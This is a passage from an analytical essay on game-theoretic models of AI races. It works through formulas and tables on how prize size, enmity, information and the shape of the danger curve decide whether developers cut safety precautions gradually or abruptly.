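Such mixtures amount to a gradual cut if the danger is proportional to the number of unsafe developers. A fall in their share from 80% to 60% then reduces the danger by a quarter, as a modest increase in everyone's precaution might. If one unsafe developer is enough to cause the full damage, as in the RAND model, the same fall doesn't reduce the danger. In both cases, a company choosing its own level of safety work still faces a jump.

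A mixture of extremes can also arise when contestants have more than two choices. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* describes earlier findings that when individuals can contribute any amount to a joint venture, small, occasional changes can gradually split a uniform population into cooperators and cheaters. An industry could have split into very careful and very careless companies in the same way, even if every company could choose any level of precaution.

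## What changes if a catastrophe also destroys the prize?

In the linear example, the winner kept its prize even if a catastrophe followed. That assumption might fit a company whose founders sell their shares the day after the breakthrough and whose AI causes damage a year later. It doesn't fit a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI altogether, since nobody would be left to enjoy the profits. A disaster that people survive could also destroy the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* mentions a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would leave the winner with nothing to sell.

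Suppose, then, that the winner enjoys the prize only if there is no catastrophe. Everything else stays the same, including the shared loss *D*, which each contestant suffers on top of any prize it forfeits. The payoff becomes

payoff = *B* × chance of winning × chance of no catastrophe − *D* × probability of catastrophe.

### The jump becomes a slope

If a catastrophe also destroys the prize, a contestant that cuts its precaution raises both its chance of winning and the risk that the prize is lost. The first cut from full precaution is the most attractive, because the prize is still fairly safe. Later cuts are worth less because the prize is in more danger, which lowers the value of an extra chance of winning it, and because the contestant is already more likely to win, so it has more to lose if the danger grows.

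The table shows one contestant's expected payoff when its rival is fully careful, using the same numbers as before (*a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *D* = 100).

| Prize | No precaution | One-third precaution | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 50 | 23.75 | 24.44 | 25 |
| *B* = 60 | 30.5 | 30.67 | 30 |
| *B* = 70 | 37.25 | 36.89 | 35 |

At a prize of 60, the contestant does best with an intermediate level of precaution. Cutting precaution from 1 to 0.9 raises its payoff by 0.185, but cutting it from 0.1 to 0 lowers its payoff by 0.085. In the original example, both cuts changed its payoff by the same amount.

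To find the best level for any prize, suppose both contestants are at precaution *s* and one of them makes a tiny cut of size ε. Its chance of winning rises by *a*ε/2. The prize survives with probability 1 − *q*(1 − *s*), so the expected gain is

(*a*ε/2) × *B* × (1 − *q* + *qs*).

The same cut raises the probability of catastrophe by *q*ε/2. A catastrophe would cost the contestant *D* and also its even chance of the prize, so the expected cost is

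(*q*ε/2) × (*D* + *B*/2).

The contestant stops cutting where the gain equals the cost. Solving for *s* gives

*s*\* = 1/(2*a*) + *D*/(*aB*) − (1 − *q*)/*q*.

The contestant takes full precaution if the formula gives more than 1 and none if it gives less than 0. Only the middle term depends on the prize, and it shrinks as the prize grows. With the numbers above, the formula reduces to 200/*B* − 3, so the contestant takes full precaution up to a prize of 50, one third of full precaution at 60, and none from about 67.

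| Prize | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution if the prize survives a catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precaution if a catastrophe destroys the prize | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |

Precaution now falls gradually as the prize rises from 50 to 67, instead of dropping abruptly at 40, but it still reaches zero. The contestants also remain far from their joint optimum. At a prize of 60, both take one-third precaution and each expects a payoff of 12.67, whereas each would expect 30 if both took full precaution.

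The derivation assumed that the contestants were equally careful, but the answer is the same if they aren't. A careful rival makes the prize more likely to survive, which makes speed more attractive. But a careful rival is also easier to beat, which gives the contestant more to lose in a catastrophe. In this example, the two effects cancel exactly, so *s*\* is still a dominant strategy and the contestant's choice still doesn't depend on trust.

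Destroying the prize makes the decline in precaution noticeably more gradual only when the worst-case risk, *q*, is high. If *q* is 2% instead of 20%, precaution falls from full to none as the prize rises from 4.08 to 4.17. Nobody could estimate the value of winning an AI race that precisely, so an observer would see a sudden drop.

### When no prize is large enough for zero precaution

If the race is dangerous enough, the zero corner disappears. Consider two contestants that have almost no precaution left and a prize so large that *D* is negligible beside it. The prize survives with probability 1 − *q*, so cutting the last bit of precaution brings a gain proportional to *a*(1 − *q*). The cost is proportional to *q*/2, because each contestant has an even chance of the prize that it is endangering. The cost is larger if

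*q* > 2*a*/(1 + 2*a*).

Above this bound, a larger prize can't reduce precaution to zero, because it raises the value of speed and the value of safety by the same proportion.

At *a* = 0.5, the bound is 50%. With a worst-case risk of 60%, the formula becomes 1/3 + 200/*B*. Precaution is full up to a prize of 300, then falls to one half at 1,200 and 0.35 at 12,000, but never below one third.

The bound is lower when luck decides most of the race, falling to about 17% at *a* = 0.1. At that speed advantage, a worst-case risk of 20% is enough to keep both contestants at full precaution whatever the prize, whereas in the original example they dropped all precaution once the prize passed 200.

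Adding contestants can push labs back to the least precaution allowed, even when a catastrophe destroys the prize. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, up to 95%, because the model reserves 5% for safety. With two labs, each chooses 11%; with three, 50%; and with four or five, the full 95%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. With more labs, each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from.

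Gan built the 50% research share into the model, and the other shares follow from it. They show that the same assumptions can produce an interior solution in a small industry and a corner solution in a larger one. The 50% bound is specific to the linear example, since four of Gan's labs take no precautions even though the danger is well above 50%.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In their 2013 model, published in *AI and Society* in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues also assume that disaster destroys the prize.

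In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. As before, *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

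The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting precaution. Dropping all precaution always adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 2, a weak team may be nearly two points behind a strong one and unable to catch up by cutting precaution. If µ is 0.2, capability can put a team at most 0.2 points ahead, and a modest cut in precaution by a rival can overturn that lead.

In the terms used so far, the prize *B* is *e*, the difference between winning safely and losing safely. The shared loss *D* is 1 − *e*, which is what a losing team forfeits if the winner's AI fails. The worst-case risk *q* is 1, because a winner with no precaution is certain to cause a disaster. The linear formula gives a positive level of precaution whenever *q* is 1, so the 2013 model's assumption about *q* weighs strongly against zero precaution.

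Unlike in the linear example, only the winner's precaution affects the danger. A careless team that loses does no harm, because it never finishes its AI.

### When no team knows its own capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The researchers thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation in AI research, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

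Since the teams have the same information, suppose they all choose the same precaution *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team considers cutting its precaution by a tiny amount ε.

The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more likely to fail by ε, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

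*s* = µ/(*en*),

or full precaution if µ is at least *en*.

As precaution falls, the gain from a further cut shrinks towards zero, because the team is improving its odds of winning a prize that a catastrophe will probably destroy. The loss from the cut stays at ε/*n*, so it must exceed the gain at some point before precaution reaches zero.

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, each team sets its precaution at 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that cut its precaution to 0.4 would win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising its precaution to 0.6 would also lower its expected payoff, to 0.243.

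If the rival takes no precaution, a team that also takes none would win half the time, but every win would cause a disaster, so its payoff would be zero. A team that took one-third precaution instead would win only 22% of the time, when it happened to be much more capable, but a third of those wins would be safe, giving it an expected payoff of about 0.074. Two teams with no precaution are therefore not in equilibrium, since either would gain by being more careful.

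*Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains the point without mathematics. A team that spends nothing on safety is trying to take over a world that will be worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a more valuable world. According to the notes, Bostrom says the race may lead to minimum precautions, but in many models it would only lead to less safety than people would want.

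A stronger desire to beat the other team reduces precaution gradually. With two teams and µ = 1, teams take full precaution until enmity reaches 0.5. Precaution then falls to 0.83 at an enmity of 0.6, 0.67 at 0.75 and 0.5 at 1. Adding teams also reduces precaution gradually. With full enmity and µ = 1, five teams each take a precaution of 0.2, and a hundred teams each take 0.01.

These results don't depend on the assumption that only the winner's precaution counts. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also let the loser's precaution affect the danger and find that precaution falls. If both teams' precaution counted equally in the two-team example, each would take 0.25 instead of 0.5, because cutting corners would do only half as much damage to a team's own AI, and at full enmity the team wouldn't care about the damage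 to its rival's.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability can adjust its precaution to its chances. If the team's capability is *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take less precaution than strong ones because they will probably lose anyway, and a team that loses has no AI of its own to go wrong.

For two teams with full enmity, the formula gives *s* = *x*/2. To see why, suppose a team cuts its precaution by 0.01. A rival that is 0.02 more capable also takes 0.01 more precaution, so its score is only 0.01 higher. The cut therefore lets the team overtake any rival up to 0.02 more capable, which raises its chance of winning by 0.02/µ. Each extra victory is worth *s*. The loss from the cut is 0.01 multiplied by *x*/µ, the chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is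 half of *x*.

Strong teams give up part of their advantage to take more precaution, which brings the scores closer together and makes it easier to overtake another team by taking less. When µ is 1, even the most capable team possible takes only half precaution, the same as every team took when none had any information, and all weaker teams take less.

### When everyone knows everyone's capability

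If all capabilities are public, the best team wins, but it has to stop the second-best team from overtaking it. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. A laggard can overtake a leader with precaution *s* by taking slightly less than *s* − Δ. It would then get a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. The laggard is willing to lose as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

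The leader takes as much precaution as it can without provoking the laggard, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or full precaution if Δ is at least *e*.

When enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a precaution of 0.6. If the laggard lets the leader win, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. To overtake, the laggard would have to keep its own precaution just under 0.3, which also gives it an expected payoff of about 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake.

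The laggard's precaution matters too, because the leader would slow down if it had nothing to fear from the laggard. Emery-Xu and colleagues remove luck from a more general model and find that the laggard chooses (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. In the example, that is 0.3, just enough to draw level with the leader. At full enmity it is zero, so the losing team takes no precaution, but this does no direct harm because that team never finishes its AI. A researcher who counted teams with zero precaution would find one in nearly every such race, even though the winner was still taking some care.

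### How dangerous is the race?

The next table gives the probability of disaster with two teams and full enmity, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| Importance of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 0.2 | 90% | 93% | 93% |

A disaster happens with probability 1 − *s*, so the winner's average precaution is one minus the average probability of disaster. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, this average falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 as capability becomes less important, and it reaches zero only when µ does.

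Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When µ is 2, two teams that know nothing about either team's capability take full precaution. If their capabilities become public, the leader takes full precaution only when it is at least one point ahead, which happens in a quarter of races.

When µ is 1, halving the enmity *e* to 0.5 makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge, because a laggard that minds losing less is easier to deter. The three risks are then 0%, 56% and 42%.

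Adding teams usually increases the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match the cases to Cold War history. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, which privately believed it was far behind, rushed to build more. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet space programme was at least level with the American one, and the United States then prioritised its own delayed satellite project. Both stories fit the model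 but are weak evidence for it, because they show that states sped up but don't measure how much safety they gave up.

### How much depends on certain disaster?

The founding model of AI races therefore predicts that teams reduce precaution gradually. Precaution varies smoothly with the enmity between teams, the number of teams and the importance of capability, and the winner's precaution reaches zero only in limiting cases.

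The smoothness is fairly robust, but the distance from zero depends on the assumption that an AI built without precaution always causes a disaster. Suppose that it does so only with probability *q*, so that the winner's AI is safe with probability 1 − *q*(1 − *s*). Repeating the derivation for teams that know nothing about capability gives

*s* = µ/(*en*) − (1 − *q*)/*q*.

The last term is the same as in the linear example. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, precaution falls from 0.5 when *q* is 1 to 0.25 when *q* is 0.8. Neither team takes any precaution when *q* is two thirds or lower, which includes the 20% risk in the linear example. At those risks, an AI built without precaution still has a good chance of working, so even a reckless team gains from winning.

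The winner still takes some precaution if capabilities are public. A laggard that already takes no precaution can't go any faster, so a leader that is 0.3 points ahead can always take a precaution of 0.3 and win. Lowering *q* can reduce the leader's precaution to 0.3 but no further.

### What happens in an exact tie?

With public capabilities, Δ/*e* is zero when the two best teams are exactly equal. They reach zero precaution by undercutting each other.

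Suppose two equal teams both set precaution at 0.5 and enmity is 1. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If one team cuts its precaution to 0.49, it wins for certain and its payoff rises to 0.49. The other can then cut to 0.48 and become the certain winner. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of process as a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

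When two teams know they are equally capable, either can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by taking slightly less precaution than the other, so they keep cutting until they take none. Whichever team wins is then sure to cause a disaster. Neither can prevent this alone, because if one became more careful, the other would win and cause the disaster instead. The teams that didn't know their capabilities could avoid this outcome because a careful team might still win by turning out to be much more capable than its rival.

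An exact tie is unlikely when capability can take any value, but a small lead raises precaution only slightly above zero. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.01 points ahead takes a precaution of 0.01, which means a 99% chance of disaster. If two leading labs are publicly known to be about equally capable, the model's gradual reduction in precaution is almost as dangerous as a sudden drop to zero.

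In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model with no maximum speed, where the leader again goes just fast enough to deter its rival. In a worked example where the lead is half of what the best outcome would require, the leader uses about three and a half times as much AI as it ideally should, and humanity's chance of survival falls from about two in three to one in four. As the lead shrinks towards zero, the leader's use of AI grows without limit.

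## How does the shape of the danger curve decide between a jump and a gradual cut?

In the linear example, equal increases in speed added the same amount of danger. With real technologies, danger may rise unevenly. The final month of testing might catch only trivial faults, so a lab could skip it almost safely, or the first shortcut might add most of the danger. The danger curve, which gives the probability of catastrophe at each speed, would then bend, and the way it bends helps determine whether precaution falls gradually or in a jump.

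Whether precaution jumps or falls gradually depends on how a contestant's payoff varies with its own speed when its rival's speed is fixed. If the payoff curves downward, like the top of a hill, the contestant reduces its precaution gradually as the prize grows. If the payoff is a straight line or curves upward, like a bowl, the best speed is always at one end of the range, so precaution jumps.

### Hilltops and valleys

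A contestant's payoff at speed *x* is *U*(*x*). At an interior solution, going slightly faster or slower must not help, so the slope *U*′(*x*) must be zero. This is the first-order condition. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley, where any change of speed helps, so the second-order condition requires that the slope not be rising at the solution, or *U*″(*x*) ≤ 0.

If *U*″ is negative over the whole range, the payoff has a single peak, which moves smoothly as the prize grows until it reaches the end of the range. If *U*″ is positive throughout, any point with zero slope is the worst choice.

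Let *P*(*x*) be the chance of winning and *R*(*x*) the probability of catastrophe. When the winner keeps its prize after a catastrophe,

*U*″(*x*) = *B* × *P*″(*x*) − *D* × *R*″(*x*).

Both terms are zero in the linear example. The payoff curves downward if danger rises faster and faster as speed increases (*R*″ above zero), or if each extra step of speed adds less to the chance of winning than the one before (*P*″ below zero). Some kinds of luck can cause the second condition.

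The same rule explains why precaution fell gradually when a catastrophe also destroyed the prize. *U*″ then has an extra term, −2*B* × *P*′(*x*) × *R*′(*x*), which is negative because speed raises both the chance of winning and the danger. At a prize of 60, with a fully careful rival, the payoff is 30 + 2*x* − 1.5*x*². It peaks at a speed of two thirds, which corresponds to the precaution of one third in the earlier table.

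### Bending the danger curve

Suppose now that the winner keeps its prize again, and that the probability of catastrophe is

*q*(*x*₁^*k* + *x*₂^*k*)/2.

As before, *a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *D* = 100. The risk is zero when both contestants are fully careful and 20% when neither takes any precaution, and the exponent *k* determines how it rises in between. At *k* = 1, the curve is a straight line, as before. A contestant at half speed adds a quarter of the danger it would add at full speed when *k* = 2, and 71% of it when *k* = 0.5.

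A tiny increase in speed brings a contestant 0.25*B* per unit in expected prize money and costs it 10*kx*^(*k* − 1) per unit in expected damage. When *k* is above 1, the cost rises with speed, so the contestant accelerates until the two are equal, at

*x* = (*B*/(40*k*))^(1/(*k* − 1)),

or goes at full speed if the formula gives more than 1. The rival's speed doesn't appear, so this is still a dominant strategy. The table gives the best level of precaution, 1 − *x*.

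| Danger curve | *B* = 30 | *B* = 40 | *B* = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| *k* = 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0 |
| *k* = 1 | 1 | any level | 0 |
| *k* = 0.5 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 |

At *k* = 2, speed grows in proportion to the prize, and precaution reaches zero only at a prize of 80. A contestant gives up a little precaution for even the smallest prize, because the first bit of speed is almost harmless. At *k* = 1.1, the speeds in the three columns are about 0.02, 0.39 and 1, so nearly all the decline in precaution happens between prizes of 30 and 44. At *k* = 1.01, precaution falls from 97% to zero between prizes of 39 and 40.4.

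The jump at *k* = 1 is the limit of these ever steeper slopes. No real danger curve is perfectly straight, and the difference matters mathematically, but a slight bend would hardly change what anyone could observe.

When *k* is below 1, the jump at a prize of 40 is real. At *k* = 0.5 and that prize, the contestant's payoff is lowest at a speed of 0.25, where it is 2.5 below the payoff at either end of the speed range. At that speed, the contestant accepts half of the danger it could cause for a quarter of the possible advantage. Because the slope is zero there, a modeller who checked only the first-order condition might mistake this minimum for an equilibrium.

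When a catastrophe destroys the prize, a danger curve with this bend can also make a contestant jump to zero precaution instead of cutting it gradually. If *k* is 0.5, a contestant with a careful rival and a prize of 60 expects 30 from full precaution, 27.8 from half and 30.5 from none, so it chooses none. It would have chosen one third of full precaution if the danger curve were straight. The jump from full precaution to none happens at a prize of about 57.

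The shape of the danger curve doesn't by itself determine whether a contestant jumps or cuts gradually, because that shape depends on the unit of speed. Suppose *k* is 2 but a contestant's advantage in the race also grows with the square of its speed. Then *x*² replaces *x* throughout the linear example, and the jump at 40 returns. The contestant is accepting more danger for a better chance of winning. It chooses an intermediate speed if each extra percentage point of that chance adds more danger than the last, and its lowest or highest speed if each adds the same amount or less.

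### A published race close to the boundary

Gan calculates how much danger his three labs will accept to save a month. His "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard. In the main version of the model, this value rises as labs devote more of their computing power to capability research. At half, it reaches 0.083, the smallest reduction for which a racing lab will accept a month's delay. Beyond that point delay becomes worthwhile, so labs stop there.

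A lab that arrives a month earlier has had less time to accumulate safety knowledge, which adds about 0.108 to the hazard at that research share. But it has also spent one month less with a dangerous system in use, which subtracts about 0.026. If the labs could make the same progress in 9 months instead of 18, with the same total danger at full speed, each month of exposure would be more dangerous, and avoiding one would subtract 0.064.

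The value of a month would then peak at a research share of 16% and fall beyond it. Gan could still choose a contest strength that makes the slope zero at 50%, but that would be a low point. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by going to the 95% maximum. If Gan leaves the contest at its original strength, the labs go to 95%.

Even with the 18-month period, where the solution is interior, the share of computing power that labs put into research rises steeply with the winner's prize. Gan divides what the labs stand to gain into a prize for the winner and value that every surviving lab keeps. If the prize is a quarter of the total, labs put 8% of their computing power into research. If it is half, they put in 50%, and if it is three quarters, they reach the maximum of 95%.

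The change is more modest when measured in months, though it looks like a near-collapse of restraint. The labs would take about 29, 18 and 15 months respectively, because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace, and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The corner in Gan's model means maximum speed, with the reserved 5% still going to safety.

### When a little precaution does a lot

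The first units of precaution may be far more effective than the rest. A lab that has no safety tests at all might find its worst faults in a week, while a lab with a hundred tests might gain little from another. Suppose that the risk in the example is

*q* × (1 − the average of √*s*₁ and √*s*₂).

A contestant that devotes 1% of its effort to precaution now removes 10% of the danger it could cause, and one that devotes 25% removes half. Another small unit of precaution still costs 0.25*B* in expected prize money, but it saves 5/√*s* in expected damage. The two are equal at

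*s* = (20/*B*)²

for prizes of 20 or more, and below 20 the contestant takes full precaution.

| Prize | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0% | 10% | 16% | 18% |

Precaution never reaches zero, however large the prize, but at a prize of 200 it is only 1%, and the risk is 18%, compared with 20% with no precaution. A theorem that contestants always take some precaution may therefore do little to reassure anyone who would suffer in the catastrophe. The contestant also gains little from that last 1%. Its expected payoff is only 0.5 higher than with no precaution, so a safety team with a fixed cost above 0.5 would not be worth hiring.

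The result also depends on the curve's shape very close to zero precaution, where the square-root curve becomes infinitely steep. Suppose instead that the first 1% of precaution removes the same tenth of the danger, but at a constant rate. The contestant would then stay at 1% for prizes from 200 to 400 and drop to zero above 400. Experiments are unlikely to distinguish these two curves, even though only the second allows zero precaution.

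### When danger has a critical point

A danger curve can bend one way at low speeds and the other way at high speeds. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives a reason to expect this. He assumes that a technology causes a catastrophe beyond some critical level of power or freedom, and that nobody knows what that level is. The danger curve then gives the probability that a contestant has passed it.

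If contestants think the critical level is probably somewhere in the middle of the range, danger rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing *x*^*k* in the example with 3*x*² − 2*x*³ gives the danger curve this S shape. The payoff then curves downward below half speed and upward above it.

Precaution now falls gradually, to 0.85 at a prize of 30, 0.79 at 40 and 0.75 at 45. Just above 45 it drops to zero, and the risk rises from about 3% to 20%. A contestant that cuts precaution past the range where danger rises fastest might as well cut it to zero, because the remaining cuts add little danger and still improve its odds of winning.

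This pattern would be hard to predict from developers' past behavior. An observer who watched the prize grow from 10 to 45 would see small, regular cuts in precaution and might reasonably expect them to continue.

### When one contestant's danger depends on the other's

So far in this section, each contestant has added a separate amount of danger, so neither needed to guess what the other would do. Suppose instead that each independently causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2*x*. One contestant's precaution then does less good if the other is reckless, because there is a 20% chance that the rival will cause a catastrophe anyway. A contestant drops all its precaution at a prize of 80 if its rival is careful, but at 64 if its rival is reckless. Between those prizes, both careful and both reckless are equilibria. At a prize of 70, each contestant's payoff is 35 if both are careful and −1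 if both are reckless. If two careful contestants become reckless when the prize rises above 80, neither will become careful again alone until it falls below 64.

Polborn takes the dependence further by letting only the fastest contestant's speed determine the danger. A slower contestant can then speed up without adding danger, so it catches up with its rival. Going faster than the rival would add danger. This abrupt change in the effect of extra speed can keep both contestants at the same intermediate speed, even if one wants the prize more than the other does.

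Whether they stay there depends on what Polborn calls the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when speed rises by 1%. If two contestants' chances of winning are proportional to their speeds, the elasticity must be at least *B*/(4*D* + 2*B*) for them to stay. When *D* is 100, a catastrophe also destroys the prize, and the danger rises linearly to 20% with the faster contestant's speed, then precaution in the most careful equilibrium is 0.62 for a prize of 40, 0.29 for 100 and zero for 200.

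That decline is gradual, but it happens only in the best case. Both contestants taking zero precaution is an equilibrium whatever the size of the prize, for the same reason that acceleration by both countries was in the RAND model. Polborn mentions the argument that players of such games will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. The curvature rule describes how one contestant responds to a given rival, so it can't rule out a collapse in precaution caused by a loss of trust.

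### Splitting resources between safety and speed

Two published models let contestants divide resources between safety and speed in any proportion. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In a disaster, every developer loses a fixed amount, and the winner also loses its prize.

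Performance and safety both follow power laws. If the exponent for performance is one half, four times as much computing power produces twice as much performance. Safety is measured as the odds against a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. Higher performance may make a system harder to keep safe, and a third exponent measures how much harder.

These assumptions favour interior solutions. To see why, suppose two identical developers have exponents of one half, performance doesn't make safety harder, and they lose only the prize if there is a disaster. Let *u* be the chance that a developer's own system causes a disaster. Using 1% more computing power for performance raises its chance of beating an equal rival by about 0.25%. Using 1% more for safety raises its odds against a disaster by 0.5%, which raises its chance of avoiding one by about 0.5% × *u*.

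The developer's expected prize is proportional to both chances, so it does best to spend on safety and performance in the ratio 0.5*u* to 0.25, or 2*u* to 1. The share that goes to safety is therefore

2*u*/(1 + 2*u*).

A developer whose system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster puts 29% of its computing power into safety. At a 10% chance it puts in 17%, and at 1% only 2%. The share approaches zero only as the danger does, so here a tiny share is a sign that a little computing power is enough to keep the danger low. In the square-root example above, a tiny share went with nearly the greatest possible danger.

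I would not treat this as strong evidence against zero precaution, because several features of the model favor spending something on safety. A disaster destroys the prize, a developer that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause one, and with exponents below 1 the first units of safety spending are extremely effective. Jensen and colleagues also find their equilibria numerically, by letting each simulated developer respond to the others until none would gain by changing, and they check their conclusions at a finite set of parameter values. They report that multiple equilibria were rare unless the payoffs had a discontinuity.

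Their clearest threshold concerns the price of computing power. Suppose both exponents are one half, so that doubling both budgets raises performance by 41%. If performance does not make safety harder, the odds against a disaster also rise by 41%. If those odds instead fall with the square of performance, they drop by 29%, because the extra safety spending doesn't fully offset the effect of higher performance. For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes a disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. At the threshold between these cases, the price's effect on the risk of disaster changes sign, but precaution doesn't jump.

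The critical market size in the 2026 model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is a similar threshold. Above it, firms race for something that has negative value to them, as Dziuda described. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, changes sign at the critical size. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few competitors, extra resources can let firms do more safety work as well as capability work.

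The model's main result also points to interior solutions, in which firms spend on both safety and speed. As more firms enter, each moves a larger share of its resources from safety to speed. It can do so only if it was spending something on safety, so firms must spend on both at some levels of competition. The result doesn't show how steeply the safety share falls, or whether it would reach zero in a crowded enough market.

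In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, more contestants lead to more precaution when the prize is small compared with the shared loss. At a prize of 40 in the example above, going from two to five contestants raises precaution in the most careful equilibrium from 0.62 to 0.72. A small lead is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, while the danger still depends only on the fastest contestant. In the 2026 paper, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms make the race riskier because the assumptions are different.

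A public promise to go slowly changed nothing in the linear example, but it can work in the 2026 model. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and slower progress should lead its competitors to slow down too.

### What evidence exists on the real danger curve?

No one can plot the curve from data, because there is no record of AI catastrophes at different levels of precaution. Published models instead rely on assumptions that make the math manageable, on forecasters' judgment, or on measurements of something related.

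The measurements are better for speed than for safety. Jensen and colleagues cite several experiments in which the performance of neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, followed a power law in computing power. They acknowledge that far less research exists on safety, but cite two papers with evidence of a similar pattern on some safety benchmarks. A benchmark counts failures on a set of test questions. Halving those failures might halve the chance of catastrophe or leave it almost unchanged, depending on whether the dangerous faults resemble the ones in the test.

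Gan fits his curve to two judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40% if the government caps each company's estimated risk. He treats the second figure as the result of a 12-month pause, which is his own assumption. He also assumes what share of the danger comes from using a system rather than training a stronger one, and what share comes late in the process. His lower case uses a full-speed probability of 25%, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

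Most of these numbers concern the height of the curve, *q*, rather than its bend. To estimate the bend, a forecaster would also need to estimate the risk at intermediate speeds. In the example with *q* = 0.2, the risk when both contestants go at half speed is 5% if *k* is 2, 10% if the curve is straight and 14% if *k* is 0.5. Experts whose estimates of *q* differ by a factor of ten are unlikely to agree on which of those is closest. They would also have to estimate how much going at half speed reduces a lab's chance of winning.

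Estimates of what safety work achieves have a similar weakness. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower case. These figures follow from an assumed return to safety effort. In his racing paper, for example, he assumes that the half of safety learning that needs computing power grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety.

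Other models give the danger curve different shapes. In the 2013 model, danger falls in a straight line as the winner takes more precaution. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, and that each further step ahead adds no more danger than the last. When two firms are level in their model, both can pause while capability is only slightly too advanced, and race once it is far too advanced. The gap between capability and safety is not the same as speed, so this curve can't be copied directly into the linear example, but its shape makes restraint less valuable to firms that have already gone too far.

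Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had to judge the danger curve without any past catastrophes to learn from. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy. Under any one physical model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Bomb designers sometimes had the wrong one, as when they treated an isotope in an early hydrogen bomb's fuel as nearly inert and the bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated.

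## Do luck and disagreement about the danger smooth the jump?

The linear example already allows for luck, but the luck is evenly spread, so each step of extra speed adds the same amount to the chance of winning. Other kinds of luck make that amount vary, and the right kind of variation would make contestants cut their precaution gradually. Disagreement might also smooth the jump, because contestants with different opinions of the danger need not all drop their precaution at the same prize.

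### Two formulas for the chance of winning

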